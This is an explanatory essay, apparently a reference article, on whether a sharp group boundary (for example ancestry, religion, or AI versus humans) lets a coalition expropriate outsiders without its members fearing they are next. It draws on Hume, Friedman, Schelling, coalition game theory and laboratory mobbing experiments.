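# Group boundaries and selective expropriation: how to judge whether a coalition could take from outsiders without its members fearing they are next

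## The argument and the ideas it uses

Selective expropriation means taking the property of one group, by force or by law and without compensation, while everyone else keeps theirs. A coalition strong enough to do this may still hold back, because its members could conclude that their own property is no longer safe. According to one argument, a sharp and widely recognised boundary between groups removes this fear. If everyone expects the taking to stop at the boundary, those on the safe side can take part and still trust one another. The boundary may be based on ancestry, religion or sex, and in a recent debate it lies between AI systems and humans.

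Property is often secure for some groups and insecure for others in the same country. In *Security of Property Rights for Whom?*, Lawson-Remer (2011) used new indicators of property insecurity for ethnic and cultural minorities. She found that in many countries marginalised groups face a significantly higher risk to their property than foreign investors and domestic elites do. The indices economists usually use don't show this difference because they were designed to rate the risk to foreign investors. Lawson-Remer traces the inequality largely to political power, so her results leave open how much a recognised group boundary helps to protect the groups whose property is secure.

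### Why the strong often hold back

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive uses Alaska to illustrate the puzzle. The state's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war if Alaska resisted. Sympathy for Alaskans is part of why they leave Alaska alone, but Guive thinks the main reason is that seizing everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property throughout the country and cause an economic collapse.

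Economists have proposed other reasons for restraint. In the model of *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024), people without property rights invest little because they expect the elite to seize whatever they build. The elite can do better, without giving up any control, by extending property rights to more groups. This makes spending on public goods more attractive to the elite.

*Guarding the Guardians* argues that rulers can credibly promise to protect individual rights only if power is less concentrated than they would later like. Sharing power works because it increases the number of people willing to defend the existing order against threats from inside or outside the ruling group. Their particular characteristics make no difference. If that is right, the safety of a coalition's members depends on how widely they share power among themselves, and a clear boundary around the group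 adds little.

### Property as a mutual expectation

Guive's explanation belongs to an old line of thought, in which property is secure because people expect one another to respect it. David Hume described this respect in *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), as a convention that needs no promise, like the coordination between two men rowing a boat. I leave your goods alone provided you leave mine alone, and each of us knows that the other sees the same advantage. The convention gains strength slowly, as people learn from experience how inconvenient it is to break it. Hume held that people restrain themselves only because they expect the same restraint from others.

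A course handout, Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018), models this as a game. Each of two people can take the other's possessions or leave them alone. Each gets his best result if both refrain from taking, his second best if both take, and his third best if he refrains while the other takes. Mutual taking is stable, since neither person gains by stopping alone. Mutual respect is stable too on Hume's view, so the two could end up in either situation, depending on what each expects of the other.

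The handout puts question marks in place of some payoffs, including one that matters a great deal here, which is what a person gets by taking from someone who leaves his goods alone. If he can keep what he takes and still benefit from everyone's restraint, he has every reason to take. Hume's convention survives because others stop showing restraint toward someone who has shown none. The boundary argument is, in effect, that this penalty disappears when the victim is outside a recognised group boundary.

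The economist David Friedman worked out the mechanism in more detail in *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994). He wanted to explain, without appealing to law or morality, why people respect property, because he found both explanations incomplete. Police and courts protect owners, but the behavior of police and judges also needs explaining. Moral belief cannot account for much either, since most land has probably changed hands unjustly at least once, yet billions of people still respect the present titles.

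Friedman's answer is about what people will fight for. In a later essay for Cato Unbound, *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010), he defined a positive right as a description of behaviour. I have a positive right not to be killed if the consequences of killing me would probably deter you. Birds and fish hold territory in this sense. The owner fights harder the further an intruder comes in, and a fight to the death would leave both worse off, so the intruder usually retreats.

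Human property works similarly in Friedman's account. Suppose two farmers of roughly equal strength live on either side of a stream, with no government over them. Both gain if they accept the stream as the border and stop fighting. The slightly stronger one then asks for a small tribute, and points out that paying it would do the other less harm than a fight. The other can believably refuse, because he would lose much more than the tribute. He would give up the only line that both of them recognise, and there would then be, in the essay's words, "no natural limit" to what his neighbour could demand next.

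Friedman's *a positive account of rights*, a restatement for general readers, moves the example to a suburb. A man says he will dump his rubbish over your fence unless you pay him five dollars a week, which is less than it would cost you to clear the rubbish or go to court. Friedman predicts that you will refuse and spend far more than five dollars on resisting. A breach makes an owner ask where the breaches will stop, and if he can't tell, he treats a small loss as the beginning of a large one.

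Most of Friedman's support comes from examples of this kind and from cases that other people documented. In the best of those cases, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over straying animals and shared fences by their own norms, in several cases ignoring the relevant law. This is good evidence that expectations can secure property without legal enforcement, but it concerns neighbours of similar standing and is of little help in judging how a strong coalition would treat a weak group. Friedman's reasoning is also about the victim of a demand. To explain why the other forty-nine states leave Alaska alone, it has to apply to bystanders as well, who must see someone else's loss as a threat to themselves.

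### Focal points and exceptions

The farmers settle on the stream because it is a focal point, an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine having to meet a stranger in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called his sample unscientific and noted that his respondents' location, in New Haven, Connecticut, may have influenced the choice of station. The result still shows that strangers can coordinate far better than chance would allow if one option stands out to all of them. An option's salience is the degree to which it stands out.

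Which option is salient depends on who is choosing. In Friedman's example, two people each pick a number from the same list and win a prize if they match. Two mathematicians would probably pick 2, the only even prime, while most other people would pick 100. To be salient, an option also has to be the only one of its kind. For the New York problem, Friedman first thought of the top of the Empire State Building, but then learned that it had four observation decks, one on each side, with nothing to single out any of them.

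A focal point can be a place, a rule, or an agreement that people have already made. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, a man with an axe cuts down a tree for a man with an orchard, who has agreed to give him a bushel of apples in return. The orchard owner then refuses to hand over the apples. The woodcutter is no stronger than before, but his threat to cut down the orchard is now more believable because he is defending terms that both men recognise.

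Friedman thinks it is incomplete to say that the woodcutter is simply protecting his reputation for enforcing deals. A man who always fights has a consistent policy, but so does a man who gives in the first time, fights the second, and keeps alternating. Other people more readily recognise always fighting as a rule.

Friedman argues that it would have been far cheaper for Britain to move all the Falkland Islanders to England and support them for life than to fight for the islands in 1982. But others could recognise "defend our boundaries" as a rule only if it made no exception for the Falklands. If exceptions to property rights always look as arbitrary as that one, no coalition can expropriate a group without casting doubt on property rights as a whole.

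Some exceptions look quite natural, though, and Friedman describes one. He considers the tax collector morally equivalent to a thief, yet he pays the tax collector and would fight the thief, because of what he believes other people will and will not resist. Taxpayers do not conclude from a tax bill that burglary has become acceptable. Hundreds of millions of people live with this recognised exception to the security of their property and still save and invest. Taxation therefore shows that people can distinguish a permitted taking from a forbidden one and hold stable expectations about both. It does not show that seizing a whole group's property would be equally harmless to everyone else, because taxation is limited and falls on nearly everyone.

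Hume described property rights that stop at the edge of a group. In *Of Justice*, from his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who live among us but are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He argued that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that they could hold no property against us, because the rules of property serve those who can benefit or harm one another, and restraint towards these creatures would bring us no advantage.

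Hume thought that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves in this position towards American Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice in dealing with them. He also observed that men in many nations denied women all property, and that men, when united, were physically strong enough to keep doing so. But he wrote that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" through their influence on individual men. The two cases suggest that superior strength may not be enough if members of the stronger group have close ties to outsiders.

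### The premises

A coalition is a set of people, or of other agents, who act together, and a winning coalition is one strong enough to impose its will on everyone else. The group boundary is the feature that determines whose property the coalition respects. Those on the protected side are insiders, and the rest are outsiders. *Electable and Stable Insiders' Coalition Governments* (Kollintzas and Pechlivanos, 2025) uses these words in a related sense. Its insiders are the groups that an elected government supports at the expense of everybody else, and its outsiders may be the majority. The risk of being next is the probability an insider assigns to losing his own property after the outsiders have lost theirs.

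The argument has five premises:

1. The coalition can win, even if the outsiders resist.
2. The boundary is obvious to all, and each insider expects the other insiders to see the same one.
3. Insiders can tell which side of the boundary any given owner is on.
4. Taking pays: the insiders gain more from the outsiders' property than they lose by seizing it.
5. No insider expects the others to use a second boundary against him.

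Insiders can therefore take the outsiders' property and still trust one another. They replace the rule in Hume's convention, "leave everyone's possessions alone", with "leave insiders' possessions alone".

The fifth premise does not follow from the second, because a group with an obvious outer boundary can also have obvious divisions within it. If a coalition defined by religion seizes the property of unbelievers, its members may all agree on who the unbelievers are but still belong to different sects, regions and classes. Any of these divisions could determine whose property is taken next. An obvious boundary gives the coalition a natural place to stop, but an insider also needs to know whether a smaller coalition among his allies would gain by going further.

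The opposing claim is that any expropriation weakens everyone's security, including that of the insiders who carry it out. People who have broken a rule once can break it again, so each insider has reason to fear being next.

Guive defends this claim but adds that the fear restrains a coalition only if its members would lose more than they would gain by moving to another focal point. Both sides therefore agree that the outcome depends on expectations, but they disagree about whether a rule that protects only insiders can be as firm as one that protects everybody.

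Each step below tests a premise, to judge boundaries of this kind and find what weakens them. The first step tests the fifth premise, because an insider who thinks he is likely to be expropriated next has little reason to join the coalition, no matter how clear the boundary is or how rich the outsiders are.

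## Step one: estimate how much an insider risks being next

Once a coalition has taken the outsiders' property, its members can form smaller coalitions against one another. An insider's risk depends on which of these smaller coalitions could win, whether their members could then trust each other, and who would defend the victim. Game theorists have worked on these questions since 1944. In most of their models, players differ only in strength or wealth, not in religion or ancestry, so the models show how safe insiders would be without a recognised boundary to protect them.

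### Dividing a sum by majority

Suppose three players have $100 each, and any two of them can impose a new division of the $300 on the third. Players 1 and 2 can vote themselves $150 each and leave player 3 with nothing. Player 3 can then propose $200 for player 2 and $100 for himself, which both of them prefer. That leaves player 1 with nothing, but he can then make player 3 a better offer.

No division of the money among three players is safe, because at least one player always holds some and the other two can vote to take it and split it. Being in the winning pair gives a player no lasting protection, because the excluded player can offer that player's partner more to switch sides.

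John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), therefore looked for sets of divisions that are stable as a group. One division overturns another if two players both get more under it. A set is stable if no division in it overturns another in it, and every division outside it is overturned by at least one inside it. One stable set of the $300 game consists of the three divisions in which two players get $150 each and the third gets nothing. Moving from one of these to another benefits only one player, so no pair will vote for the move. In any other division, at least two players have less than $150, and those two can overturn it by taking $150 each.

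Von Neumann and Morgenstern also found "discriminatory" solutions. Convention gives player 3 a fixed amount, say $30, and players 1 and 2 bargain over the remaining $270. The stable set contains every split of the $270. None of these splits overturns another, because whatever player 1 gains, player 2 loses, and player 3 gets $30 either way. If a proposal gives player 3 more than $30, players 1 and 2 have less than $270 between them, and both can gain by returning to the convention. If a proposal gives him less, he can join whichever of the other two would get less, take $30 and offer that player up to $270. The same reasoning works for any fixed amount below half of the total, including zero.

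Owen (1970), in *The Four-Person Constant-Sum Games; Discriminatory Solutions on the Main Diagonal*, also says a solution discriminates against a player if it gives him a constant amount. Every four-person game in which the players compete for a fixed total has such solutions, so they are not limited to three-player games.

This is probably the closest formal theory comes to the boundary argument. Even when the players are equally strong, a convention that singles out one of them can be stable. The mathematics doesn't determine which player is singled out or how much he gets, but a recognised boundary could determine both.

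However, the insiders get much less from the convention than the argument implies. The set includes the division in which player 1 takes $270, player 2 takes nothing and player 3 keeps his $30. An insider can end up worse off than the outsider, because the convention only fixes the outsider's share and excludes him from the bargaining. The insiders still have to fight over the rest.

### Allies who cannot make binding promises

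Victims of expropriation often lose their power along with their property, whereas a loser in the $300 game keeps his vote and can come back in the next round. "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies" (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models this loss of power. Each person has a fixed amount of power. A coalition with more than half the total power can eliminate everybody else for good, and each surviving member's share of the spoils grows with his share of the coalition's power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the survivors are free to do the same to one another.

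Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could eliminate the weaker. The person with power 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others, and the person with power 4 refuses to join the person with power 5. No pair forms, and since the person with power 5 can't beat the other two together, all three survive.

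They are protected because no pair is safe. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin generalise this by defining a coalition as self-enforcing if no subgroup could eliminate the remaining members and then hold together itself. The economist Gordon Tullock had expected a junta to shrink, plot by plot, until one man remained. In this model it stops shrinking earlier if everyone looks far enough ahead, because people refuse to join a plot that would make them the next victims.

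If a fourth person with power 10 joins them, the first three can eliminate him because they have 12 between them. They also know they will be safe with each other afterwards. He cannot break them up by offering two of them an alliance, because they will see that he could overpower both once the third was gone. The three therefore expropriate the strongest person in the society at no risk to themselves and without needing a group label.

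*Too Big to Prevail*, a working paper on coalitions whose members can renegotiate how to divide the prize after the coalition forms, similarly predicts that a player can suffer from being "too strong". The paper's experiment supports this. Power therefore makes an insider harder to rob but also gives his allies a reason to leave him out.

These results assume that people look several moves ahead, and many do not. At the University of Hawaii, 132 undergraduates played a version of the game for money, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. Each played up to fifteen games with changing partners, usually for a pot of $5. As with powers of 3, 4 and 5, no pair is safe, so the theory predicts that all three players will stay in. In about 30% of the early games and 40% of the later ones, all three did. In the first few rounds, at least half of the games ended with a single player taking everything.

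The weakest player made the costliest mistake by joining a pair. A pair with the player of power 35 would pay him $1.82 if it lasted, compared with $1 if all three stayed in. About half of the weakest players accepted when someone offered them a pair. But when the weakest player himself proposed the pair with 35 and it formed, his partner then eliminated him 79% of the time, which made the pair worth about 38 cents to him on average.

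Players learned to avoid this during the session. In the final game, all three stayed in more often when the pot was $50 (62%) than when it was smaller (40%), although a session-by-session comparison could not rule out chance. The high stakes of large-scale expropriation should make people careful, but most participants will be doing it for the first time. The experiment suggests that some insiders will join a coalition that is bound to turn on them, so an insider weighing his own risk should not take his allies' willingness to join as evidence that joining is safe.

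In other laboratory experiments, coalitions have held together better than theory predicted. Participants who bargained repeatedly over a budget kept the same partners and the same shares from one round to the next. Players in those games could not eliminate each other, so the results show only that alliances can last when a betrayed partner can still retaliate.

### Which sizes are stable

When members are nearly equal in power and a simple majority decides, the model gives a precise answer. Only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing. The reasoning builds up from the smallest case:

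- A single ruler has no allies to fear.
- Two people are unsafe, because one is bound to be slightly stronger and can eliminate the other.
- Three are safe. Any two could eliminate the third, but the pair would then fall apart.
- Four and five are unsafe, because three members are a majority and can trust each other afterwards.
- Six are unsafe as well. They can divide into two groups of three, and the slightly stronger group wins and then holds together.
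- Seven are safe. Three members are no longer enough to win, and a group of four, five or six would win but not hold.

If a coalition of *n* members is self-enforcing, the next larger self-enforcing coalition has 2*n* + 1 members. In a coalition of any size between the two, some group of *n* members has at least half of the power and can take over. In a coalition of 2*n* + 1, no group of *n* has that much power.

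If a boundary divides ten nearly equal agents into seven and three, the seven can take everything the three own and then trust one another. If it divides them into six and four, the six can win just as easily, but three of them can then remove the other three. An insider who has no idea which three will be removed faces a 50% risk of being next.

A clear boundary does not by itself stop further taking. Even if the six share an ancestry that everyone recognises, and all of them have said that the taking would stop with the four, three of them will still gain by going further and will be safe once they have done it.

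Three insiders who want to take over from the six still have to find each other. Ten trios are strong enough to do it, and members who are unsure which trio will form may prefer to leave things as they are. This supports the boundary argument if the six are otherwise alike. But if three of them also share a language or a birthplace, this second boundary helps them find each other, as the first one helped the six. In the model, any seven of the ten agents can be safe, and there are 120 ways to choose the three outsiders. A boundary can therefore determine who the victims are in the first round and again in the next.

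The exact numbers are not very reliable. If the agents have exactly equal power and a tie protects the side under attack, two people can live together safely, since neither can beat the other. The self-enforcing sizes are then 1, 2, 4 and 8, so among the ten agents a coalition of eight is safe but one of seven is not. A difference in power too small to measure is enough to switch between this list and the one for slightly unequal powers. The model also ignores how hard it would be for plotters in a coalition of a million to organise hundreds of thousands of people in secret.

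An insider's risk also changes when the coalition's membership does. A safe coalition of seven becomes unsafe if death or desertion reduces it to six, or if it admits an eighth member. *Guarding the Guardians* concluded that sharing power more widely protects rights, but in this model a wider coalition can be more dangerous to its members than a narrower one. An insider can judge the risk better by asking whether any subgroup strong enough to take over could also hold together.

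Seizing property can upset the balance of power within a coalition. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin keep each person's power fixed. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* examines what happens when power changes with a person's share of the resources, and finds that coalitions may fail to be self-enforcing in some cases. To see how this could happen, suppose the people with powers 3, 4 and 5 seize property worth another 6 units of power. If they share it equally, they have 5, 6 and 7, and no one can beat the other two. If the strongest keeps all of it, he has 11 against their combined 7 and can expropriate both of them. An insider therefore needs to know who will control the proceeds before joining.

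### Who defends the current victim

Fear has a different role in *Pillage and property* (2006), by the economist J. S. Jordan, where it leads people who would be next to defend the current victim. His games have no law, and any coalition can take the property of a less powerful one with certainty and at no cost. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Jordan shows that some distributions of wealth can still last because potential victims defend each other in this way.

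Suppose Anna owns half of all the wealth, and Ben and Clara own a quarter each. Anna is stronger than Ben, so she can take his quarter if Clara stands aside. Anna would then own three quarters, and Clara couldn't stop her from taking the rest. Clara foresees this, so she sides with Ben to protect herself, even if she doesn't care about him. Together they own as much as Anna, which is enough to stop her because she can take only from a weaker side.

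Anna can't get Clara's help by offering her a share of Ben's quarter either. If Anna keeps any of it, she will own more than half and can expropriate Clara next. If Clara gets all of it, Anna gains nothing from the attack.

This balance is easily upset. Anna can take everything if she owns 52%, but if she owns 48%, Ben and Clara can take all of her wealth, divide it equally and live safely with half each. Jordan proves that the stable sets in his games contain only a finite number of distributions, so nearly any small change in wealth upsets a stable distribution. Real property survives such changes every day, probably mostly because of things these games leave out, such as the cost of fighting.

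With other holdings, the same reasoning implies that a coalition can take from an outsider without its members fearing they are next. If three people own a third each, two of them can take the third person's wealth and end up with half each. Neither can then rob the other, so neither has reason to fear being next. Jordan's games show that self-interested bystanders, like the other forty-nine states in Guive's Alaska example, may have reason to protect a victim, but whether they do depends on what everyone would own afterwards.

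A recognised boundary can make an insider less safe. Suppose Anna and Clara are insiders, Ben is an outsider, and Clara believes that Anna will stop at the boundary. Clara therefore stands aside while Anna takes Ben's quarter. Clara was safe before because she and Ben together could match Anna. Now she is safe only if Anna keeps to the boundary when she no longer has to. If Anna doesn't, Clara's trust in the boundary will have made her vulnerable.

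Jordan and Obadia, in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, study a version in which numbers count first and wealth only breaks ties. The attackers don't need a majority of all the players, or even half of them. They need only outnumber the people directly affected. Two people can rob one in a society of a hundred if the other ninety-seven think it is none of their business. A boundary is useful to a coalition for this reason, since it tells most people that an attack doesn't affect them. For an insider the question is whether others would feel the same about an attack on him. (Third parties beyond the coalition may resist too, which is a matter for step four.)

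### How much risk is worth accepting

Some risk of being next may be worth taking if the outsiders are rich enough. The acceptance rule below is this reference's own illustration. It assumes that insiders own equal amounts, share the proceeds equally, would be safe if they left the outsiders alone, and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average outcome.

Suppose outsiders own a share *s* of all wealth and *k* insiders own equal shares of the rest. Each insider starts with (1 − *s*)/*k* and has 1/*k* after the taking. If his risk of being next is *q*, and he would then lose everything, he can expect (1 − *q*)/*k*. This is more than he started with only if *q* < *s*, so he should join only if his risk of being next is below the outsiders' share of total wealth.

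Suppose ten insiders and a group of outsiders have a total wealth of 100. If the outsiders own 20% of it, expropriating them raises each insider's wealth from 8 to 10, so he can accept any risk of being next below 20%. If the outsiders own 1%, his wealth rises only from 9.9 to 10, so he can accept only a risk below 1%. Poor outsiders are usually easier to expropriate, but an insider should be nearly certain that he won't be next before he joins in.

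Changing the assumptions moves the threshold:

- If the insider already faces some risk, he can accept more. With a 10% risk of losing everything anyway and outsiders who own 20%, he gains as long as his risk after the taking is below 28%.
- If insiders are unequal, the rich should be more reluctant. Suppose one insider owns 44 and nine own 4 each, and everyone receives 2 from the outsiders. The rich one can accept a risk of about 4%, and the others can accept up to 33%.
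- If the insider dislikes risk, he can accept less. Suppose his satisfaction grows with the square root of his wealth. His limits are then about 10.6% and 0.5%, roughly half of what they were.

The rule also makes a more important assumption, which is that surviving insiders get nothing from those who fall. If the survivors instead divide the property of the fallen, nothing is wasted, and each of the ten insiders is equally likely to fall, then each gets a tenth of everything on average, which is more than he had at the start. A risk-neutral insider would therefore always join, even if he knew that the taking would continue.

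Fear of being next therefore restrains insiders only if later rounds would destroy wealth, if ruin would hurt them more than an equal gain would help them, or if they have reason to expect to be among the losers. The weaker member of a pair might expect this, as might a generation of AIs that expects to become obsolete. The claim that any expropriation frightens everybody depends on at least one of these conditions, and which insiders are afraid depends on which condition applies.

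### What the taking reveals

An insider seldom knows his risk in advance, so he has to infer it from what the coalition does. A sharp boundary can help him do this. Suppose there are two kinds of coalition. One takes the outsiders' property and stops at the boundary, and the other keeps taking until it has everything. Insiders at first think there is a 10% chance that theirs is the second kind. Then it takes the outsiders' property. Both kinds would do this, so the insiders should still put the chance at 10%.

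Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an answer that depends on how often the kind that stops would also have taken from the outsiders. Suppose the boundary is so widely accepted that it would have done so 90% of the time. The probability that the coalition is the dangerous kind is then

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.11.

Suspicion rises from 10% to only 11%. Nearly every coalition would have done the same, so the act says little about this one. Now suppose the boundary is vague or disputed, and the kind that stops would have taken from these people only 10% of the time. The probability becomes

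0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.53.

The same act now makes it more likely than not that the coalition will take from insiders too. This is the strongest reason to think that a sharp boundary reduces fear. It also explains Friedman's tax example, since nearly all governments tax, including those that otherwise respect property.

If the dangerous kind of coalition eventually takes from everyone, an otherwise safe insider's risk of being next equals his suspicion that the coalition is that kind. Under the acceptance rule, a risk of 11% is acceptable when the outsiders own 20% of the wealth but far too high when they own 1%. A risk of 53% is too high in both cases. Even a perfectly recognised boundary can't bring his risk below the 10% he started with, because he learns nothing from an act that every coalition would commit.

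The 90% figure, which describes what restrained coalitions do at this boundary, also needs its own evidence. The best evidence would be many past cases in which coalitions took from such outsiders and then stopped. If nobody has ever taken property across a boundary, insiders can't know whether a restrained coalition would, and they may reasonably be alarmed by the first case even though everyone can see the boundary.

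Besides revealing what kind of coalition this is, the taking may set a precedent that changes what people do later. Even if everyone already knows that the coalition will stop with outsiders, so that the taking reveals nothing, it may leave behind officials who have learned how to confiscate property and courts that have accepted it. It also makes an exception to Hume's rule of leaving everyone's possessions alone, which the next group to propose an exception can cite.

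Bayes' rule leaves out the chance that taking changes the coalition, but a rough figure shows that this could be important. With a sharp boundary, the risk of being next starts at 11%. If taking turns one in ten restrained coalitions into the kind that keeps taking, the risk rises to about 20%, which is nearly the most an insider can accept when outsiders own a fifth of the wealth. In Friedman's farming example, the fear behind refusing a small tribute is mainly about precedent. A sharp boundary answers that fear only if it still looks like a limit after the coalition has taken everything on the other side.

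Taking from outsiders can frighten insiders because of what it reveals about the leaders or because of the precedent it sets, and each effect calls for different evidence. If insiders fear what it reveals, those who know the leaders well should stay calm, and new leaders should reassure the rest. If they fear the precedent, even the leaders' closest allies have reason to worry, and a change of leadership won't restore their trust while the new powers to confiscate remain in force.

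## Step two: ask whether everyone would expect the same boundary

Plotters inside a coalition can use a shared language or birthplace to find each other. The coalition as a whole must also coordinate, because its members can rely on a limit on expropriation only if they all have the same limit in mind. Schelling's work on bargaining and war explains when people converge on such a limit.

### Why advances stop at conspicuous places

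Schelling imagined two army commanders who cannot communicate. Each wants more ground, but both would rather halt than fight a damaging battle. He concluded that both will stop at a focal point such as a river or a ridge, as Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) recount in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. The line may give one commander much better land, but the other accepts it because there is no other line that both would recognise.

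A river also helps a retreating commander, much as the stream helped Friedman's farmers. His opponent can see why he might hold there, but is likely to push again if he stops in the middle of a plain. Schelling found the same pattern in haggling, where a car salesman who calculates his lowest price at $2,507.63 can expect the buyer to ask for $2,500.

He explained some limits in war the same way. The armies of the Second World War followed a rule against using gas on each other. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, and the two sides had no obvious common answer to any of them.

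A good boundary is therefore obvious and has no equally obvious alternative just beyond it. Suppose a government confiscates every estate larger than 1,000 hectares. Someone who owns 900 hectares has reason to worry, because 500 is also a round number and could be the next limit. If the government instead confiscates the estates of a foreign crown, local owners can see why it might stop there, however much land they have.

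### Listing the rivals

You can test a proposed boundary by listing every other line that people could draw through the same society and asking whether one of them clearly stands out. The list should include differences that nobody acts on now, as well as the option of leaving everyone's property alone, which has the advantage of making no exceptions.

The rival boundaries that are hardest to spot are those that fit the same victims. Suppose a government of farmers takes the property of a community of foreign merchants who live in the capital. This fits a rule against foreigners, merchants or city-dwellers. A native merchant in the capital is safe under the first rule but not the other two, while a foreign farmer is at risk only under the first. Both can see who lost property, but they cannot tell from this which difference counted. A boundary reassures insiders most when they share no conspicuous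 feature with the outsiders.

Each person's safety depends on where he expects the others to draw the line, so it isn't enough to ask people where they would draw it themselves. *Breaking Bad* (Seidel, 2025) describes an experiment, the Cinderella Game, that comes close to measuring these expectations. Participants ranked fictional people by how likely a group was to exclude them, and earned more the closer their ranking came to the group's. A high body-mass index and red or coloured hair were the main visible features that put someone near the top, and low trust and a readiness to retaliate were the character traits that did. The pattern was stable across demographic groups.

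Some participants then learned that two of the fictional people had been among the top five in an earlier experiment, and moved those two up their own lists. Learning what others have chosen can therefore strengthen a boundary that was only one of several candidates. A coalition's leaders, or a faction that wanted a different boundary, could use this effect by announcing the one they prefer.

### How groups pick a victim

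Abbink and Doğan (2019), in *How to choose your victim*, studied what happens when a group can take from one of its members. In their mobbing game, four players interact for 20 rounds, and in each round every player can nominate one of the others or nobody. If three players nominate the fourth, he loses his payoff for that round and the three receive extra money. Otherwise all four keep their normal payoff. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Mobs rule in the economics laboratory* (2020), 860 people took part in 42 sessions in Amsterdam and Cologne.

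| Treatment | Frequency of successful mobbing |
|---|---|
| No gain to the mob | 6.3% |
| Low gain | 16.6% |
| Medium gain | 45.0% |
| High gain | 74.1% |
| One player poorer than the rest | 48.6% |
| One player richer than the rest | 71.1% |

If all four players nominated someone at random in every round, three of them would agree on the fourth about 15% of the time. The groups with medium and high gains agreed far more often, though only a letter distinguished one player from another. Agreement usually began by accident, when two players happened to nominate the same person and the third joined them in the next round. In groups that went on to have a victim for at least three rounds, reaching agreement took an average of 3.5 rounds when gains were high and 6.3 when they were low.

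Groups then tended to keep choosing the same victim. With high gains, 13 of 17 groups chose the same victim in at least half of the rounds. Taking turns as victim would have left everyone better off over the whole game, but hardly any groups did this.

This partly supports the boundary argument, because three people with no way to make promises kept taking from the same person instead of turning on each other. But the victim received a new payoff every round, so the mob never had to look for another victim. Outsiders who have lost their land and savings have little left to take, and the mobbing game does not show what the three would have done if their victim had run out of money.

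Abbink and Doğan labelled the players M, T, G and P after Mather, Travers, Greenhill and Pearce, according to a footnote reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Mobbing Game* (2018). The four men escaped from a Tasmanian prison camp in 1822 in a party of eight. When the food ran out, they conspired to kill and eat the others. When no others were left, they turned on one another until only Pearce was alive.

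#### What the fear test found

People might join a mob because they fear it will turn on them if they don't. To test this, Abbink and Doğan made one player safe from being mobbed. If fear drove mobbing, groups with a safe player should have mobbed less, since he had no need to protect himself by joining. Mobbing did not fall, even in larger groups where more people had to agree. Safe players nominated others more often and were more likely to be part of a mob. Abbink and Doğan concluded that greed was the main motive and that they had no evidence of fear.

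That result counts against the idea that frightened insiders join a coalition to avoid becoming its victims. The boundary argument is that fear can also keep people from taking part at all. The safe players give this argument some support, because people who could not lose were more willing to take. Abbink and Doğan attribute this to impunity, and an insider who trusts the boundary believes he has a similar impunity.

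But an insider is much less protected than the safe players were. The experiment's rules made it impossible to mob a safe player, whereas a group boundary protects an insider only while the others choose to respect it. The players also risked only one round's earnings, which is too little to show how people would behave if they might lose everything they owned.

The evidence for greed is also incomplete. Marginal Revolution points out that mobbing increased the group's total earnings when the mob's gain was large, so the experiment did not fully separate greed from a wish to raise that total. The paper still finds greed the better explanation, because many people joined mobs even when the victim lost a lot and they gained only a little.

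#### Wealth and colour as markers

Making one player poorer or richer than the other three gave the group an obvious target. That player was about equally likely to be the victim whether poorer or richer. Groups with a poorer player mobbed about as often as groups without one, while having a richer player raised the rate from 45% to 71%. Abbink and Doğan found no sign that pity influenced the choice of victim.

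A further treatment made one player poorer and gave another a different colour. Players avoided picking someone of their own colour, even when the person of the other colour was poorer. Still, a player who stood out in either way was substantially more likely than the rest to become a victim. A group with two visible differences thus had two likely victims, because a player who shared the majority's colour could still stand out by being poorer.

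#### Letting the players talk

Real coalitions can discuss whom to expropriate. Seidel reports on a version of the mobbing game that she and Bershadskyy ran, in which groups of four could chat either before or after reading the rules. In the basic version, the three mobbers shared what the victim lost. In another, their reward for sticking with one victim rose for up to eight rounds and then stayed high.

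Chat reduced the number of nominations. Players who already knew the rules used it more often to agree to leave everyone alone than to choose a victim, and no group managed to use it to coordinate on a particular person. But the rate of successful mobbing did not change significantly, and the rising reward brought nominations back up. Communication can therefore strengthen the rule "take from nobody" relative to rules that pick a victim, as long as the profit from taking is modest.

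### Labels that mean nothing

In the mobbing game, colour singled out one person, but a group boundary has to work between people who may never have met. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Young, Epstein and Axtell, 2000) uses an economic model to show how such a boundary could arise where none existed before.

Many agents meet in pairs to divide a pie. Each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands total 100% or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Agents remember some of their recent meetings and usually make the demand that would have done best against the demands they remember, but occasionally they choose at random.

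Now give each agent one of two tags that have no meaning and no effect on the payoffs. Agents can see the tags and remember how each kind behaved. Suppose that by chance the Reds have recently made many high demands on the Blues. A Blue who expects a Red to demand 70% with probability *x*, and 50% otherwise, has two sensible choices:

- Demanding 30% always succeeds and earns 30.
- Demanding 50% succeeds only when the Red asks for 50%, and earns 50 × (1 − *x*) on average.

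The Blue does better by giving in once *x* is above 40%. As more Blues give in, Reds gain more by demanding 70%, so they do it more often. In the end every Red demands 70% from every Blue and gets it. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, because a Blue who held out for 50% would get nothing and a Red who asked for less would receive less.

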